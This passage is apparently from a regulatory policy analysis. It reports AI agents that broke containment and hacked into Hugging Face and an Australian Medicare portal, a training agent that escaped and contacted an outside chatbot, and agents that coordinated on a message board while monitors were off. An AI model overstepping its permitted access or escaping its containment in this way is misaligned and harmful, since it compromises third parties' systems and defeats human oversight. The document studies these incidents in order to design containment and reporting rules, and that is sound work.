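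OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover an attack like this one without anyone having to prove deception.

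In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act reaches models that are still in testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act's exemption for research does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never intended this test to leave its own computers. OpenAI would find it harder to claim the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) distinguished Sol from a "pre-release" model, which suggests that Sol was already on the market.

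#### What should have happened on 5 July?

The most useful time to apply the procedure is 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident over the overloaded service. Suppose OpenAI had told a regulator that day. By then, the agents had gained administrator-level access to the service, and OpenAI expected to rebuild it within days.

Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. An outside team would probably have needed longer than that to check the repair. The regulator should therefore have kept these tests suspended until outsiders had attacked the rebuilt service and failed to get through. The suspension would have delayed some research, but customers would not have lost any products.

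A reasonable official might still have let the tests resume, because an overloaded server looks like an ordinary fault. The observation in May that agents were already reaching the internet and exchanging messages would have changed that decision, but the people handling the July incident did not know about it.

Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. The record supports the claim that someone at OpenAI had seen enough to raise an alarm, but it does not show that the people who restarted the tests expected an attack on another company.

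OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had such monitors in July but did not run them on these tests. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack.

#### Severity, remedy and conduct

The worst credible harm was at least a major break-in. The monitors were off and the containment had already been defeated once, so the safeguards count as absent or untested, which gives a rating of "high". The cause also affected more than one model, which raises the rating to "extreme".

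An official could defend a lower rating. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, and that other customers' models were unaffected. OpenAI had also tested its containment beforehand. If the official counts the safeguards as weakened rather than absent, the rating starts at "moderate" and rises to "high" because of the common cause. Either rating would justify keeping the tests suspended.

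OpenAI should keep some freedom over the remedy, because it understands the cause better than a regulator could. Its agents broke into other companies partly because nobody had taught them to give up, which few officials would have guessed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI can choose how to train its agents to give up on tasks they can't solve. The regulator should dictate the monitoring, since OpenAI itself now requires it for tests in which its more capable models use tools.

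The evidence about OpenAI's conduct is mixed. The company disclosed its role two days after the alert and gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts. However, the state's complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A court can settle the dispute by comparing the state's questions with the company's answers. Either way, any leniency for disclosure should be modest, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

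The strongest reason for escalation is OpenAI's alleged response to a later incident. In August, OpenAI said that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports.

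If that is true and the alert belonged in the most severe category, then the repair had failed and a binding order should follow. California sued eight weeks after the escape. A lawsuit was the state's main way to get such an order, but it is a slow way to set a time limit for staff to stop a runaway agent.

#### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI complains that California has singled it out, so regulators should be able to explain any difference in treatment. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, which it disclosed on 30 July. According to Hardwareluxx, the test environments were misconfigured and had been left connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or pages with no login.

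These were also break-ins, and the same procedure applies. But a wrong setting is easier to fix than containment in which agents find new flaws, and an inspector can check the repair by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment. Anthropic would need a shorter remediation plan, unless its agents later got out of a correctly configured environment.

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That counts in their favour when officials consider a penalty.

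### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI asked it to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

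In November, the government tabled documents in parliament that show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox meant for tips from the public |
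| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, first see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | The government announces the break-in |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the break-in to tell Services Australia. The portal stayed online for nearly three months after the agent broke in, and anyone else could have used the same weakness during that time. Containing the incident required telling Services Australia, because only it could fix the weakness.

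OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is a good reason to postpone a full report but not a short warning. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

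Australia had no AI safety statute to apply. A government taskforce is considering whether anyone broke Australian laws against computer intrusion. Such offences usually depend on what a person intended or knew, and nobody appears to have told the agent to break in. A briefing for the responsible minister described the incident as having no regulatory implications. The government has since considered a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

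The severity rating depends on the portal and on what else the agent could have reached. The portal held aggregate statistics, so the worst harm there was limited. Limited potential harm with no safeguards in place rates as "moderate", but the rating rises to "high" because OpenAI ran other internal agents without those safeguards. Australian ministers made a similar assessment, calling the impact "relatively minor" and the break-in "utterly unacceptable".

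A regulator with adequate powers should have ordered OpenAI to notify every affected organisation within days, through a named contact who confirmed receipt. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It is searching about 50 petabytes of data for more, at a cost of over $500,000 a day. A review that large will take time, so the order should prioritise organisations whose systems are still exposed.

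Officials could disagree about the penalty. Kwon accepted that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. When the chance of discovery is that low, a large discount for self-reporting makes sense, because a heavy fine would discourage other developers from searching their old records. But the discount should apply only to the break-in, so a regulator could still fine the company for its 29 days of silence.

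The documents don't show when anybody at OpenAI first understood what the agent had done, only that the security team had recorded it by 12 August. If staff understood it in July, the delay was worse than it looks. If they confirmed the break-in only in early September, the company deserves more sympathy, though it could still have sent a tentative warning. Services Australia also took more than five days to go from the email to a shutdown, so a duty to report will work only if somebody is ready to receive the reports.

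### An untested model with open weights

Suppose a developer, Epsilon, announces on 1 June that it will publish the weights of a new model on 15 June. Epsilon promises in its framework that, before any release, outside experts will test whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. On 10 June an employee tells the regulator that nobody has run the test. Epsilon's previous model scored just below the level the company considers dangerous.

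The test would take three weeks and an independent check another week, so the results would be ready on 8 July. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so a restriction would fully work only if it took effect by 15 June. The regulator should stop publication now and let Epsilon offer the model as a monitored online service only after it passes the test.

The hold is justified even if the model is unlikely to have the dangerous ability. Suppose a four-week delay would cost Epsilon $20 million, while publishing a model with the ability would cause $10 billion of expected harm. If the test would reliably find the ability, the hold is worthwhile when the chance that the model has it exceeds 0.2%. The chance is probably well above that for a model whose predecessor nearly reached the threshold.

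The law makes this harder than it should be, because Epsilon can say on 10 June that it has broken no promise and still has five days to run the test. California's unfair competition law offers a way round this argument by letting a court stop a company that "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, but the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge in less than a week. In Europe, the Commission would need initial evidence of an infringement before it could order interim measures, and Epsilon would make the same argument there.

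The severity is "extreme" because the worst credible harm is a catastrophe and nobody has tested the safeguards. The regulator should choose the test and an independent evaluator should run it, because Epsilon was ready to publish without a test. If Epsilon voluntarily postpones publication as soon as officials call, a binding commitment could replace the order and the penalty could be small.

The answer would change if anyone could already download a model with the same biological abilities, because a month's hold would then achieve little. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has said that open models run only months behind the most advanced closed ones, though OpenAI competes with open models and has an interest in making them sound dangerous. The regulator would need test results for both the held model and the open one to know whether their abilities match.

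Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face was already using its own open models to reconstruct the July attack when OpenAI contacted it. Some regulators would therefore be more reluctant to delay a release that might help defenders. That is a serious argument for a model with strong cyber abilities and weak biological ones. It is much weaker for Epsilon's model, because the untested danger is a biological weapon and defenders would have to wait only a month.

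If the employee called on 16 June, a withdrawal order would achieve far less. Epsilon should still take down its own copy and run the test, because health agencies and other likely defenders need to know what is in circulation. The regulator could require Epsilon to get its approval before publishing any other weights. A fine would be easier to justify than on 10 June, because by then Epsilon would clearly have broken its promise.

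### The cases compared

The severity ratings use the scale for AI failures, and the last column gives the fact most likely to change the recommendation.

| Case | Law | Contain first? | Severity | Recommended response | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing training summary | EU AI Act | No | Low | Summary within 30 days, then a binding order and a fine | When the developer released the model |
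| GPT-5.3-Codex | SB 53 | Add the disputed safeguards during an outside test | Low or high | Rewrite the clause; penalty if the model was autonomous | How long the model could work alone |
| Hugging Face | California's general laws; AI Act disputed | Yes, suspend the tests | High or extreme | Required monitoring and an outside attack on the containment; binding order if the repair fails | Before the attack, what staff saw in May; afterwards, whether the September alert was severe |
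| Medicare portal | Computer-crime law, uncertain | Yes, notify the agency at once | High | Order to notify everyone affected; fine for delay where the law allows | When OpenAI understood the break-in |
| Epsilon's open weights | SB 53 and unfair competition law; AI Act | Yes, stop publication | Extreme | Hold until the model passes an independent test | Whether equally capable models are already public |
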